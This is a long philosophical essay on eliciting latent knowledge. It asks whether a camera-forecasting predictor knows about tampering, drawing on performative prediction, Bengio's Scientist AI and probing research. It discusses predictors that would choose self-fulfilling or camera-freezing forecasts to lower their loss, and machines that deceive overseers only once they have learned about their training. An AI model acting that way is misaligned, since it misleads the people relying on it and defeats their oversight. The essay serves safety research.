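Turner argues that training can select for systems that get a lot of reward without favouring systems that want it. He points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but did not produce animals that pursue this as their goal. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always comes with it. If a robot gets its reward only on reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, then training selects equally for reaching red things.

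Turner limits the claim to algorithms that directly adjust a system's tendencies to act, and he expects that some systems will care about reward a little, as some people do. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since come to think reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. A predictor trained only on video would not have learned the concept that way.

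Turner mentions loss only briefly, saying that it also reshapes a system's computations. But his argument is stronger for a predictor trained on recordings than for the robot. When the predictor forecasts a frame of a recorded video, that frame is already in the file, and the forecast can't change it. Training therefore never strengthens a computation for having made the world easier to predict. The same is true of a language model trained on a fixed body of text. It can continue a story with a smuggler's plan for crossing the border or a customs officer's plan for catching him, without having any more interest in one plan succeeding than in the other.

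### What a predictor would do if it pursued accuracy

Whether a predictor has an aim affects its behaviour once its forecasts can change the events they predict. Robert Merton, the sociologist who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used a bank run as an example of such a forecast.

Suppose that a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the paper announces a chance of 50% or more, depositors panic and the chance becomes 0.95. If it announces less than 50%, the chance stays at 0.3. There are then two accurate forecasts, 0.3 and 0.95, because each is correct once the paper has printed it. Their expected losses differ:

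announcing 0.3: −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.881 bits

announcing 0.95: −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits

The loss is lower for 0.95 because a near-certain event is easier to forecast than an uncertain one. A system that pursued accuracy would announce 0.95 to reduce its loss by about 0.6 bits, even if it had no aim of harming the bank. That announcement would make the run more than three times as likely.

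Readers might never object, because the forecasts would keep coming true. King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a true prediction is hard to fault, and that a series of them is even harder to fault.

A system without this aim could also end up forecasting 0.95. Suppose the paper retrains its model every month on how often runs followed the last forecast. If the first forecast is 0.4, runs follow 30% of the time, so the forecast moves to 0.3 and stays there. If the first forecast is 0.6, it moves to 0.95 and stays there. The model never compares the two losses, and its final forecast depends only on its first one.

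Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, mathematically study performative forecasts, which can influence the outcomes they predict. A forecast is a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after announcing it. They show that repeated retraining and several other procedures lead to fixed points or close to them.

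A forecaster that maximises its expected score behaves differently, and it may not even be accurate. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting one's true belief, and only that, gives the best expected score. The logarithmic loss used for the vault has this property, but the guarantee assumes that forecasts do not influence outcomes. Suppose instead that

chance of a run = 0.2 + 0.5 × announced chance

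The only accurate announcement is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.971 bits. If the forecaster announces 0.18, the chance becomes 0.29, so the announcement is 11 percentage points too low. The expected loss still falls to 0.921 bits, because the lower announcement makes a run less likely and the outcome therefore more predictable. This reduces the expected loss by more than the error increases it.

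Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an inaccurate forecast can score best under any strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one accurate forecast and the world dampens the forecaster's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If we apply the logarithmic loss to their formula, the best forecast is about 97%, which produces a run about 94% of the time. Their simulations used the quadratic score instead, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

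They also design scoring rules for yes-or-no forecasts that have limited influence on the outcome. These rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an accurate one as we like. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, as when predicting a camera frame. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation in the yes-or-no case. Chan then adds audits to the model, so that the user can check whether the expert misreported, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

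The SmartVault predictor's forecasts can affect the vault because the search acts on them. A predictor that pursued low loss could forecast a video of a good outcome for a plan that freezes the camera and a disaster for every other plan. The false forecasts for the other plans would add nothing to the loss, because the camera records only the plan that the vault executes. Once the picture froze, every frame would match the last, so the loss would be close to zero. With a live camera, even a perfect forecaster loses 0.469 bits per forecast in the shadow example.

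In the original story, the reason to tamper is that it earns good ratings from people. A predictor with an aim of its own would have a separate reason, since a camera that shows nothing new is easy to predict. It would also satisfy the action-guidance definition without relying on the accuracy view, because facts about the camera would guide its choice of forecasts, and those forecasts would serve its aim. Supporters of the user view can agree that such a predictor would know about the tampering, but they deny that an ordinary predictor has an aim of its own.

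We could adapt Turner's test to look for such an aim. He counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A predictor would instead choose between a frozen picture and a live camera feed that it can forecast well but not perfectly. We can't infer which it would choose from low loss on recorded videos, because it has no choice of input there.

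A predictor's influence can be harmful even if the predictor has no aim. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how training can favour computations that lower the loss through their effects on the world. Suppose that a language model produces an excellent explanation of a formula, many people learn it, and it spreads into papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers, so if it finds the same explanation, training reinforces it, whether or not the model wanted anything. Similarly, if the newspaper tried two predictors for a year each and kept the one with the lower loss, it would keep the one that announced 0.95. The newspaper's method of choosing would have favoured a bank run even though neither predictor pursued one.

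### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build systems that predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the first paper on his proposed "Scientist AI", argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Scientist AI is designed to have no goals and very limited affordances. The paper concedes that agentic behaviour could still arise in subtle ways.

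Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the mathematical case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause. To ensure this, they require consequence-invariant training, in which every adjustment depends only on a fixed set of data and the system's initial probabilities. The predictor's published outputs must not feed back into its training, and what happens after publication must not influence the choice of later predictors. These conditions forbid both the newspaper's monthly retraining and its trial of two predictors.

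Any agency goes into separate code, called the scaffold, which people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and another layer compares the predictor's forecasts of the consequences with preset safety limits before allowing the installation. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing an answer as an action to check in the same way. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a threshold, compared with withholding it.

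We can try this on the bank, supposing that the chance of a run is 0.3 if the paper prints nothing. Printing 0.95 would then raise the log-odds by

ln(0.95 / 0.05) − ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.79

whereas printing 0.3 would not raise them at all. Any positive threshold below 3.79 would block the harmful forecast and allow the other. Disinterest would not be enough to do this, because it takes away the reason to prefer 0.95 without providing a reason to prefer 0.3, and both forecasts are accurate.

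Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. To cause serious harm despite the check, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among those training might start from, and that consequence-invariant training does not directly favor them. The result depends heavily on that rarity, which they cannot yet measure in a trained system. It does not cover honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, or misuse of an honest predictor.

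Scientist AI supports the user view by describing a useful predictor in detail without giving it an aim. It does not show that only the users have knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues do not say so. Their predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, whereas the vault's predictor assigns them to camera frames. Its data separate "someone claimed that the camera is working" from "the camera is working", so that it can estimate whether the claim is true instead of repeating it. This separation is meant to prevent the human simulator's mistake.

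But something has to ensure that the variable labelled "the camera is working" stands for the camera's state. Bengio and colleagues say that its meaning must come from the wider pattern of evidence, not its wording. They give requirements for the data-preparation step but no finished algorithm. Removing a predictor's goals therefore does not settle what its internal states are about or whether anybody can use them.

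### Knowledge as something a user can act on

In an online discussion of eliciting latent knowledge, Ben Pace proposed a definition that makes the user essential. Under this definition, a system contains knowledge if the agent who built it can use it to work out which actions will achieve the agent's goals in the environments the agent is likely to meet. In a lifeless universe, a USB stick with blueprints for nuclear weapons contains information, as tree rings do, but no knowledge, because nobody there knows anything. But if Pace writes down an address, forgets it and looks it up later, he has had the knowledge all along, on a piece of paper in his office.

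Pace measures knowledge by what someone can achieve, by their own standards, across many situations. Alice knows something about cars if she can drive to the shop for food, and more if she can do it in a broken car. Flint also compares performance across environments, but Pace takes the standard from someone who cares about the result.

To compare what Alice and Bob know, Pace would give Alice Bob's preferences and see how well she did by Bob's standards. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that this assumes we can change what Alice wants without changing what she believes. We do not know how to separate the two in a neural network, and finding the knowledge was the original problem. Another reader suggested testing Alice with a range of goals, so that she could also count as knowing about things she does not care about. A supporter of the user view needs something like this, because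 the vault's owner surely knows many facts that have nothing to do with the diamond.

A reader's comment on Flint's post about knowledge and action describes a model from economics that makes the definition more precise. The model treats a lack of information as a limit on choice, because an agent that cannot tell two situations apart has to do the same thing in both. For example, a medieval smith who cannot distinguish two kinds of iron must treat them alike. A piece of paper showing one symbol for the first kind and another for the second would give him knowledge, because he could then treat each kind as it needs.

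Suppose that 10% of the plans with perfect-looking forecast videos tamper with the camera and lose the diamond, and the other 90% keep it safe. The owner can run a plan or leave the vault idle, in which case the diamond survives half the time. The predictor works out which plans will tamper, and its forecast videos differ accordingly, but only in the shadows, which the owner never looks at. All the plans then look the same to the owner, whose best policy is to run every one of them. The diamond survives 90% of the time. An owner who could tell the plans apart would run only the sound ones and leave the vault idle otherwise, and the diamond would survive

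0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

of the time. Knowledge of the tampering is worth five percentage points to this owner, who currently has none of it. The accuracy view gives a very different answer, because reversing the predictor's tampering feature still raises its loss by 2.54 bits.

The user view also implies that knowledge can appear without any change in the predictor. If a video engineer tells the owner to watch the shadows, the forecasts become informative to the owner. A thief who already knew about the shadows could have used the same forecasts before then. Supporters of the view can accept this, since a book in Finnish is also more informative to some readers than to others.

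### A tampering fact that nobody can read

This view makes it hard to explain what eliciting latent knowledge would involve. Suppose the predictor has computed that a plan will tamper with the camera, and no person can find this out from its forecasts or its internal computation. If knowledge requires a user who can act on it, no one and nothing yet knows about the tampering. There is then no latent knowledge to elicit, and a successful reporter would create knowledge instead of revealing it.

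Whether a direct translator reveals knowledge or creates it affects how we can judge reporters. Christiano and colleagues judge a reporter against what the model unambiguously knows, but on the user view the model has no such knowledge. We would have to judge reporters by what happened to the diamond, which the owner cannot see in the cases that matter. On either view, a direct translator helps the owner keep the diamond. The user view can also explain why the human simulator is worse, since an owner who relied on it would lose the diamond more often.

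The predictor may already have a user that is not a person: the search, which has an aim because it chooses plans by their expected ratings. Suppose the search selects a tampering plan. If the predictor had not computed that the tampering would succeed, it would have forecast a visible theft, and the search would have rejected the plan. Information about the tampering therefore guides the vault's actions toward high ratings. By the action-guidance definition, the vault as a whole knows about the tampering, while its owner does not.

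A supporter of the user view could accept the search as a user, and then there is latent knowledge. But that knowledge disappears if we disconnect the search and leave the predictor running, even though the predictor's computation on each input stays the same. Pace's wording excludes the search because it refers to the agent who built the system, and the owner's goal is a safe diamond, not high ratings.

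The more common reply is that a possible user is enough. Charlie Steiner used a version of it in the discussion under Flint's post to explain why an accurate map counts as knowledge even if nobody ever reads it. He argued that we expect maps to be legible to the people around them, so we class a map as knowledge before we see anyone use it. He warned that we cannot always tell whether a map is legible from the arrangement of its atoms, and that we also have to consider its surroundings and who might be there to read it. In an earlier comment on Flint's sequence, he made the more general point that knowledge is part of our model of a system as something like an agent, and that how we apply the model depends on the context and our point of view.

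Another reader of Flint tried to turn this into a definition. Knowledge about *X*, such as the shape of a coastline, is accumulating in a region *R*, such as a sheet of parchment, accessibly to an agent *A*, such as a helmsman, to the extent that *A* can make its behaviour depend on *X* by observing *R* and not *X* directly. The helmsman is using that knowledge if four conditions hold:

1. Changing the parchment would change how he steers.
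2. Without the parchment, he would reach his destination from fewer starting situations.
3. With the parchment, seeing the coastline as well would help him little.
4. Without the parchment, seeing the coastline would help him a lot.

The third and fourth conditions are meant to establish that the parchment helps by standing in for the coastline. The parchment should count as containing knowledge that he is not using if some small change, such as carrying it on board, would lead him to use it.

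The definition fits the reporter well. The predictor would contain knowledge of the tampering that is accessible to the owner if adding a reporter would let the owner's decisions depend on the tampering. But the reader who proposed the definition noticed a gap. A helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for this coastline, so carrying the parchment to him would change nothing. We would have to change where he wanted to go, and it is unclear how much we can change before we are no longer describing him.

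Allowing possible users creates a larger problem, because almost any record then counts as knowledge. Flint's definition excluded the data-recording go-kart, but someone could take out its hard drive and work out the shape of the course, just as someone could board a ship and read its map. A reader pointed out that we seem to have to treat the recorder and the map the same way.

The vault example has the same problem in a worse form. A reader with enough skill and time could work out the tampering from the action sequence alone. If knowledge requires only a possible user, however skilled, then the action sequence already contained the knowledge before the predictor ran. This version of the user view therefore cannot account for what the predictor achieved, and neither could conditional mutual information.

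The obvious remedy is to limit how much work the user may do. One candidate, from a reader of Flint, is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, written K(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*. If *r* is the record, then

knowledge of *x* in *r* = K(*x*) − K(*x* | *r*)

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *r*. The reader soon withdrew the suggestion as a measure of how usable a record is, because it counts the length of the program and ignores its running time. An encrypted map shows the difference. A program that tries every key until it finds a sensible coastline can be very short, so the measure gives the encrypted map almost as much knowledge as the plain one. The program might also take longer than the age of the universe.

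Counting the running time gives more sensible results. A map takes little work to read, ten thousand hours of video taken from passing ships takes a great deal, and an encrypted map without its key takes more than anyone could do. This also gives an answer to a question Flint put to Chris Leong, a reader who thought that knowledge always depends on a way of interpreting things. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. If we count the work, there is a difference, because many kinds of reader could easily get the facts out of the artefact and none could get them out of the rock.

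If the user view includes a limit on effort, the predictor can count as containing knowledge of the tampering when its internal feature takes much less work to read than the action sequence takes to analyse. The answer then depends on the reader's tools. Someone with a reliable direct translator could read the feature in a moment, but someone without one might need years to find the feature and check that it stood for tampering rather than the write to memory. For that second person, the predictor would contain little more usable knowledge than the list of commands.

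## The view that knowledge does not depend on use

On the tracking view, a reliable match between an internal state and a fact is enough for knowledge, whether or not the state is ever used. A map can match a coastline even if nobody navigates by it. Likewise, the predictor knows about the tampering if one of its internal states reliably correlates with the tampering.

### Knowledge without action

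Flint came to doubt the action-guidance definition because of an example in which a sailing ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Nobody's behaviour ever depended on the map, so the definition implies that there was no knowledge on board. But a visitor to the ship would have seen an accurate map being drawn, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge just because nobody used it.

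One reader was untroubled by this and replied that the ship had only been acquiring information. One could also reply that the ship might have survived and used the map. Flint anticipates this reply by supposing that the ship is unknowingly sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it. He would still say that the ship gains knowledge on the way, and that this knowledge is lost when the ship is destroyed.

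A defender of action-guidance can answer that the crew's readiness to act is what matters. A sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble even if the jar is about to go into a furnace. Similarly, the helmsman is disposed to steer by the map even though the storm stops him. We can run the swap test on an imaginary return voyage without the storm, replacing the coast just before the ship turns back. The crew would do worse than if they had mapped the new coast from the start, so the ship passes. The data-recording go-kart still fails because nothing in it is disposed to steer by the recordings. This answer distinguishes the map from the recorder, which the appeal to a merely possible user could not do.

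Flint's robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case for this reply, because he would be concerned about its model of human psychology whether or not the cleaner acted on it. The defender can say that the cleaner has knowledge if it would use the model when it had reason to, perhaps to persuade its owner to leave a door open. But an experimenter would have to think of the right situation to test, and a deceptive machine might not use the model even then. Flint points out that a system must learn about its training process before it can deceive the people who oversee it. Until it starts to deceive them, it may behave just like an honest system. A behavioural test could then detect the knowledge only too late to be of much use.

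It may also be that no part of the cleaner's control program reads the model of psychology. The cleaner then has no disposition to use the model, although a software update might give it one. A tracking theorist would say that the knowledge was there before the update, which seems a sensible way to think about the risk. Flint is more cautious, since he wants "knowledge" to mean information that is ready for action. The vacuum cleaner example is a good reason to look for unused capacities inside a machine, but it doesn't show that a reliable match is enough for knowledge.

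The philosopher Galen Strawson goes further in *Mental Reality* (1994) by imagining creatures that cannot act at all. His Weather Watchers are intelligent, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they cannot move or signal and have no disposition to do either. A Weather Watcher might believe that rain is coming and hope that it will pass.

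According to Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, Strawson's main target is the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and any pleasant thoughts about tea are a side effect. Strawson's argument bears on knowledge indirectly. If a Weather Watcher can believe correctly and for good reason that rain is coming, it seems able to know this without being able to do anything about it.

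Strawson rejects the objection that a Weather Watcher has dispositions because it would take shelter if it had legs. He argues that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent, an answer that Milligan (2007) sets out and accepts in *Whimsical Desires*. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it would applaud if it were first organised into him. A paralysed person is already an agent and keeps her dispositions, though that may be frustrating.

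Strawson's rule also means that the predictor in the vault case does not meet the action-guidance definition merely because it would guide a search if we attached one. Attaching a search makes the predictor part of an agent, so what happens afterwards does not show that the predictor on its own was disposed to act on the tampering.

The accuracy view handles the Weather Watchers better because they form expectations. If we count an expectation as an act and its accuracy as success, we can run the swap test by letting a creature watch clouds gather in one valley and then exchanging that valley's weather for another's. Its expectation of rain would be less accurate than if it had watched the other valley's sky. A memory that doesn't help with any forecast is still a difficulty, such as a Weather Watcher's memory of a hailstorm from years ago. We would normally say that the creature knows about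 the hail, but only the tracking view implies this without further argument.

### From Nozick's conditions to a correlation

"Reliable" needs a more exact meaning before we can look for reliable matches in a network. Demski's proposal for eliciting latent knowledge takes one from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person S knows a proposition *p* if four conditions hold:

1. *p* is true.
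2. S believes *p*.
3. If *p* were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If *p* were true, S would believe it.

The third condition is called sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Together they require the belief to follow the fact, which is why philosophers speak of truth-tracking. None of the conditions refers to action.

Philosophers usually read Nozick's "would" as counterfactual, so they test sensitivity by imagining a world in which *p* is false. Demski thinks this gives the wrong result for a predictor, and illustrates why with a row of dominoes. The predictor sees someone push over the first domino and knows that nothing will interfere with the rest, so it knows that the last one will fall. If we intervened to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it would have seen only the push. Its belief therefore fails the sensitivity condition, and we would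 have to say that it never knew what pushing the first domino would do.

Demski replaces the counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Instead of holding up the last domino, we consider all the runs in which it stays up and count how often the predictor expected it to fall. In most of those runs nobody pushed the first domino, or there was a visible gap in the row, and the predictor expected no fall. The belief passes, as it should. In symbols, the two conditions become

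P(no belief in *p* | *p* is false) is high

P(belief in *p* | *p* is true) is high

The other two conditions are dropped because we can't check whether *p* is true in the cases where we most need the predictor's help, and finding out what the predictor believes is the problem we set out to solve. Demski combines sensitivity and adherence into a single requirement, a high correlation between the fact and the reporter's statement of it. He argues that this correlation is necessary and sufficient for us to trust the reporter.

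When a fact is rare, the correlation between announcement and fact can be low even if both conditional probabilities are high. Suppose that tampering occurs in 10% of cases, and that the reporter announces it in 95% of those cases and stays silent in 95% of the others. Out of 1,000 action sequences, 100 involve tampering, and the reporter announces 95 of them. It also gives 45 false alarms among the 900 harmless sequences. Its announcements are therefore right 95 times in 140, or 68% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.78. If tampering occurs in only 1% of cases, the conditional probabilities stay at 95%, but announcements are right only 16% of the time and the correlation falls to about 0.38.

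An owner deciding whether to stop a plan cares about how often an announcement is right, and the correlation reflects this better than Nozick's conditions do. But the same calculation shows that the correlation depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reporter. Demski warns that a high correlation in training may not last once the whole system is running. A search for plans with perfect videos will change the mix, and it may also find plans on which the reporter is wrong more often than before.

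Correlation also cannot pick out specific content. For example, it cannot distinguish tampering from a write to memory that always accompanies tampering. Demski acknowledges that basing meaning on truth-tracking does not let a statement be specific, because it connects each statement with many events that are more or less likely when someone makes it.

### A model that relates the predictor's concepts to ours

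To use the correlation, someone has to work out which states of the predictor correspond to which facts. Demski describes what this would take by distinguishing first-person from third-person language. "Left" is a first-person term because the direction it refers to depends on which way the speaker is facing, while "west" is a third-person term that people facing different ways can use to compare beliefs. A predictor that has learned only from its own camera has, in effect, a private first-person language for describing its observations.

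Demski's proposal is a third-person model, which is a probability distribution over events of two kinds. Some are events that people can describe, such as the diamond leaving the room. The others are all the steps of the predictor's computation, including any faults in the hardware. If *T* is the complete record of the computation on one input, the answer to a question about a hidden fact *Z* is

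answer = P(*Z* | *T*)

This means finding the record of the computation and reading off the model's probability for *Z* given that record. With a good enough model, we could do this for any number of predictors, each with its own private language.

The model is hard to obtain because it has to represent the predictor's training and the worlds the predictor might be in well enough to relate computational states to human-readable events. The predictor may also divide up the world quite differently from us, perhaps with no variable for objects at all. The model must then include the predictor's categories and already assign probabilities to "the diamond is in the room" in terms of them. Demski concludes that we would have to solve a translation problem before we could use the model to translate.

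Another problem is how capable the model should be. The record *T* includes the action sequence, which implies the tampering. A model that derived every consequence of its input would therefore report the tampering even if the predictor had never worked it out. Conditional mutual information failed as a measure of what the predictor had achieved for the same reason. The model should be able to follow the predictor's reasoning without going beyond it, but Demski doesn't know how to specify that level of ability or build a model that has it.

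As a fallback, he considers using human judgment as the model, by asking people to examine the predictor's computation and say what they can infer from it. He admits that this is a bit absurd, since people who could do that would already have done it. But if people would come to trust some other reporter after thinking for long enough, then their judgment, given unlimited time, would already take that reporter's answers into account. The proposal is therefore useful in theory as a standard for judging reporters, but it does not give the owner a practical way to build one.

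### Information that the forecast does not use

The tracking and accuracy views differ on information that is in the network but does not affect its forecast. Suppose every action sequence unlocks either the east door or the west door of the vault. Both doors are out of the camera's sight, and which one is unlocked does not affect any frame. One internal state of the predictor, *b*, is +1 when the sequence unlocks the east door and −1 when it unlocks the west. The forecast of the shadows depends only on another state, *a*.

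Reversing *b* leaves the predictor's average loss at 0.469 bits, so by the causal criterion the predictor does not know which door is unlocked. On the tracking view it does know, because *b* is always correct. Training does not directly reward a state like *b*, but *b* could be a by-product of processing the commands, and training would do little to remove a by-product that does not increase the loss.

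Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's internal activations, the numbers that its units produce while it runs. For the vault, they would run the predictor on many action sequences for which they know the door, and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe then computes

probability of east door = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *c*))

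where *w* gives a weight to each activation and *c* is a constant. The researchers adjust *w* and *c* until the probe fits the known cases and then try it on new ones. For a rare fact, a high score can mislead, since a probe that always answered "no tampering" would be right 90% of the time if tampering occurred in 10% of cases.

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the activations, but not that the predictor performs any such calculation. The people who trained the probe chose the question and supplied the labels, and the rest of the network may not use the direction that *w* picks out. A probe for the door would score perfectly by reading *b*, even though removing *b* would not change the forecast.

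In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. They studied BERT, Google's language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, in BERT's activations, removed the direction the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe did no better than guessing, then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

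Removing detailed information about parts of speech made BERT's word predictions much worse. Removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect on them, although probes had detected this information well above chance. How well a probe could detect a property was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it. On the accuracy view, phrase boundaries look like *b*, information that BERT held but hardly needed for its word predictions.

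Later work found weaknesses in the removal method. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe often relies partly on other features that correlate with the target, so removing those features can destroy useful information while leaving some of the target behind. Belrose and colleagues (2023) improved the method in *LEACE*, with a formula that hides a property from every linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible. Language models still predicted text less well after LEACE removed part-of-speech information, so the earlier result does not seem to have been just an accident of the older method.

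A finding of no damage is harder to interpret. These methods remove only the information a linear probe could detect, and later layers of a network can use activations in more complicated ways. The network may also contain two copies of the information, so that removing one leaves the forecast unchanged because the network relies on the other. Anyone concluding that a predictor made no use of the door would have to rule out both possibilities.

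Philosophers have developed standards for belief that distinguish holding information from using it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that an internal state of a language model should meet before we call it a belief. The state should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat a statement and its negation as both very likely. It should be uniform, meaning that the same way of reading it works across different subjects. And the model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does.

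The tracking view can accept accuracy, coherence and uniformity as signs of a reliable match. Uniformity especially helps with Demski's worry about new cases, because a probe that works on only one kind of plan may have picked up something that merely accompanied tampering in those plans. The use standard requires more than tracking, and *b* fails it, but a model can meet it without having a goal, since a change in a forecast is enough. A tracking theorist who accepts all four standards for belief would have to drop Nozick's second condition, as Demski's version already does, and say that a system can know something without believing it.

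### What a video recorder knows

Flint objects that defining knowledge as mutual information favours raw recordings over useful models, and the objection applies equally to defining it as bare correlation. On either definition, a computer that records everything in front of its camera would know more about the room than a person who forgets each observation but builds a model from it and acts on the model.

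One of Flint's readers went further and was willing to say that a rock in orbit has knowledge of human affairs, because light reflected off the Earth leaves minute traces on the rock that carry information about them. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The first reader later distinguished this from actionable knowledge, which requires a representation simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. A computer that stores only scrambled codes of what it observes would have no actionable knowledge.

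Flint doubted that simplicity could be the whole answer. Suppose he records the moon's path over many nights by carving marks in wood. The marks are very simple, but they give a reader far less power than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even one stored as a computer file in a much more complicated format.

Part of this objection depends on asking how much a thing knows in total. Tracking is a relation between one state and one fact, so a tracking theorist can say that the carved wood contains knowledge of where the moon was on those nights and of very little else. The textbook is relevant to far more questions. The theorist also doesn't have to say that the recorder knows more than the person about facts that have to be worked out.

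We can show this by limiting the probe. In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure information by how much it helps a predictor of limited power. Suppose again that tampering occurs in 10% of cases. A probe that predicts from this rate alone has an average loss of about 0.469 bits, calculated as in the shadow example.

If a linear probe predicts tampering no better with the raw action sequence than without it, the sequence contains no usable information about tampering for linear probes. If a linear probe makes almost no mistakes when given the predictor's activations, the activations contain nearly 0.469 bits of usable information. Ordinary mutual information is 0.469 bits in both cases, because the sequence determines whether tampering occurs. Usable information therefore reflects the processing done by the predictor, and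 would be zero for a recorder that only stored the sequence.

Two consequences are less welcome to a tracking theorist. First, a recorder pointed at the diamond may still know that the diamond is there, if a simple probe can find the diamond in the picture. Second, the amount of knowledge in a network now depends on which probes we allow, which brings back some of the user view's dependence on the reader's tools.

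The restricted measure also gives the predictor full credit for knowing about the door, although its forecast never depends on *b*. An owner trying to catch the thief would want this information whether or not the forecast had used it. But the owner would have less reason to trust it after the engineers had trained the predictor further, because the loss would not change if *b* stopped following the door. By contrast, the loss would rise if the state that drives the shadow forecast stopped following the tampering, and training would tend to correct it.

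## Whether the predictor knows that a sensor was tampered with

The shadow example is an easy case because the tampering leaves a trace on the screen. On both the accuracy view and the tracking view, a predictor that has worked out the tampering knows about it. On the user view, the owner doesn't know about it until somebody explains what the shadows mean.

A more skilful robber leaves a fainter trace. If the shadows froze with probability 0.6 after tampering and 0.4 without it, reversing the predictor's tampering feature would raise its expected loss by only 0.12 bits, instead of 2.54. At 0.51 and 0.49, the increase would be about a thousandth of a bit. Yet the predictor may have followed the robber's plan equally well in all three cases. A supporter of the accuracy view can reply that the bits measure how much the forecast depends on the tampering and that any dependence is enough for knowledge,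 but this reply fails when the tampering leaves no trace.

### A theft that the camera never shows

Suppose the camera shows the diamond with probability 0.99 in every case except one. If someone steals the diamond and leaves the camera alone, the probability is 0.01. Tonight's plan involves both theft and tampering, and the predictor, having worked out both, gives a 99% probability to a picture of the diamond. That forecast would have the following expected loss in each possible world:

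| What happens | Chance that the camera shows the diamond | Expected loss of the 99% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, no tampering | 0.99 | 0.081 bits |
| No theft, tampering | 0.99 | 0.081 bits |
| Theft, tampering | 0.99 | 0.081 bits |
| Theft, no tampering | 0.01 | 6.578 bits |

In the swap test, removing only the tampering leaves an empty pedestal in full view, and the forecast loses about 6.5 bits more than a forecast made for that world. Removing only the theft, or both the theft and the tampering, adds no loss because the camera still shows a diamond. By this test, the predictor knows that someone has tampered with the camera but not that the diamond is gone, which is the one thing the owner wants to ask about.

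Even whether the predictor knows about the tampering depends on what else we change when we remove the tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. If the tampering had failed, this robber would not have stolen the diamond, and the forecast would still have fit perfectly. A reckless robber would have stolen it anyway, and the forecast would have lost 6.5 bits. The predictor's knowledge would therefore depend on the robber's caution, although its forecast is the same in both cases.

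A defender of the accuracy view could insist on removing the tampering while holding the theft fixed. For the cautious robber, this means intervening twice, to stop the tampering and to force the theft. Christiano and colleagues do not forbid this, since their single-case criterion compares the real world with "some kind of counterfactual". But being free to choose the counterfactual doesn't help the defender show that the predictor knows about the theft. If we leave the camera untouched and vary only the theft, the 99% forecast does far better when the diamond is still there, as if the predictor believed that the diamond was safe.

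Christiano and colleagues consider a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, and think a model that predicts the resulting picture very likely understands that the diamond is not in the room. If we cancel the robber's whole visit, the picture stays the same, so the swap test finds no knowledge. But if we cancel only the removal of the diamond, the fake and the diamond are both on the pedestal, and a prediction that the picture will show one stone is wrong. In this second comparison the removal changes the picture, which may be why this case seems clearer than that of the doctored camera.

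One condition that Christiano and colleagues list is that the hidden fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. A diamond's location normally has such effects, though they are missing on tonight's input. Because the condition does not mention the particular input, a flawless theft can meet it and still fail the single-case criterion.

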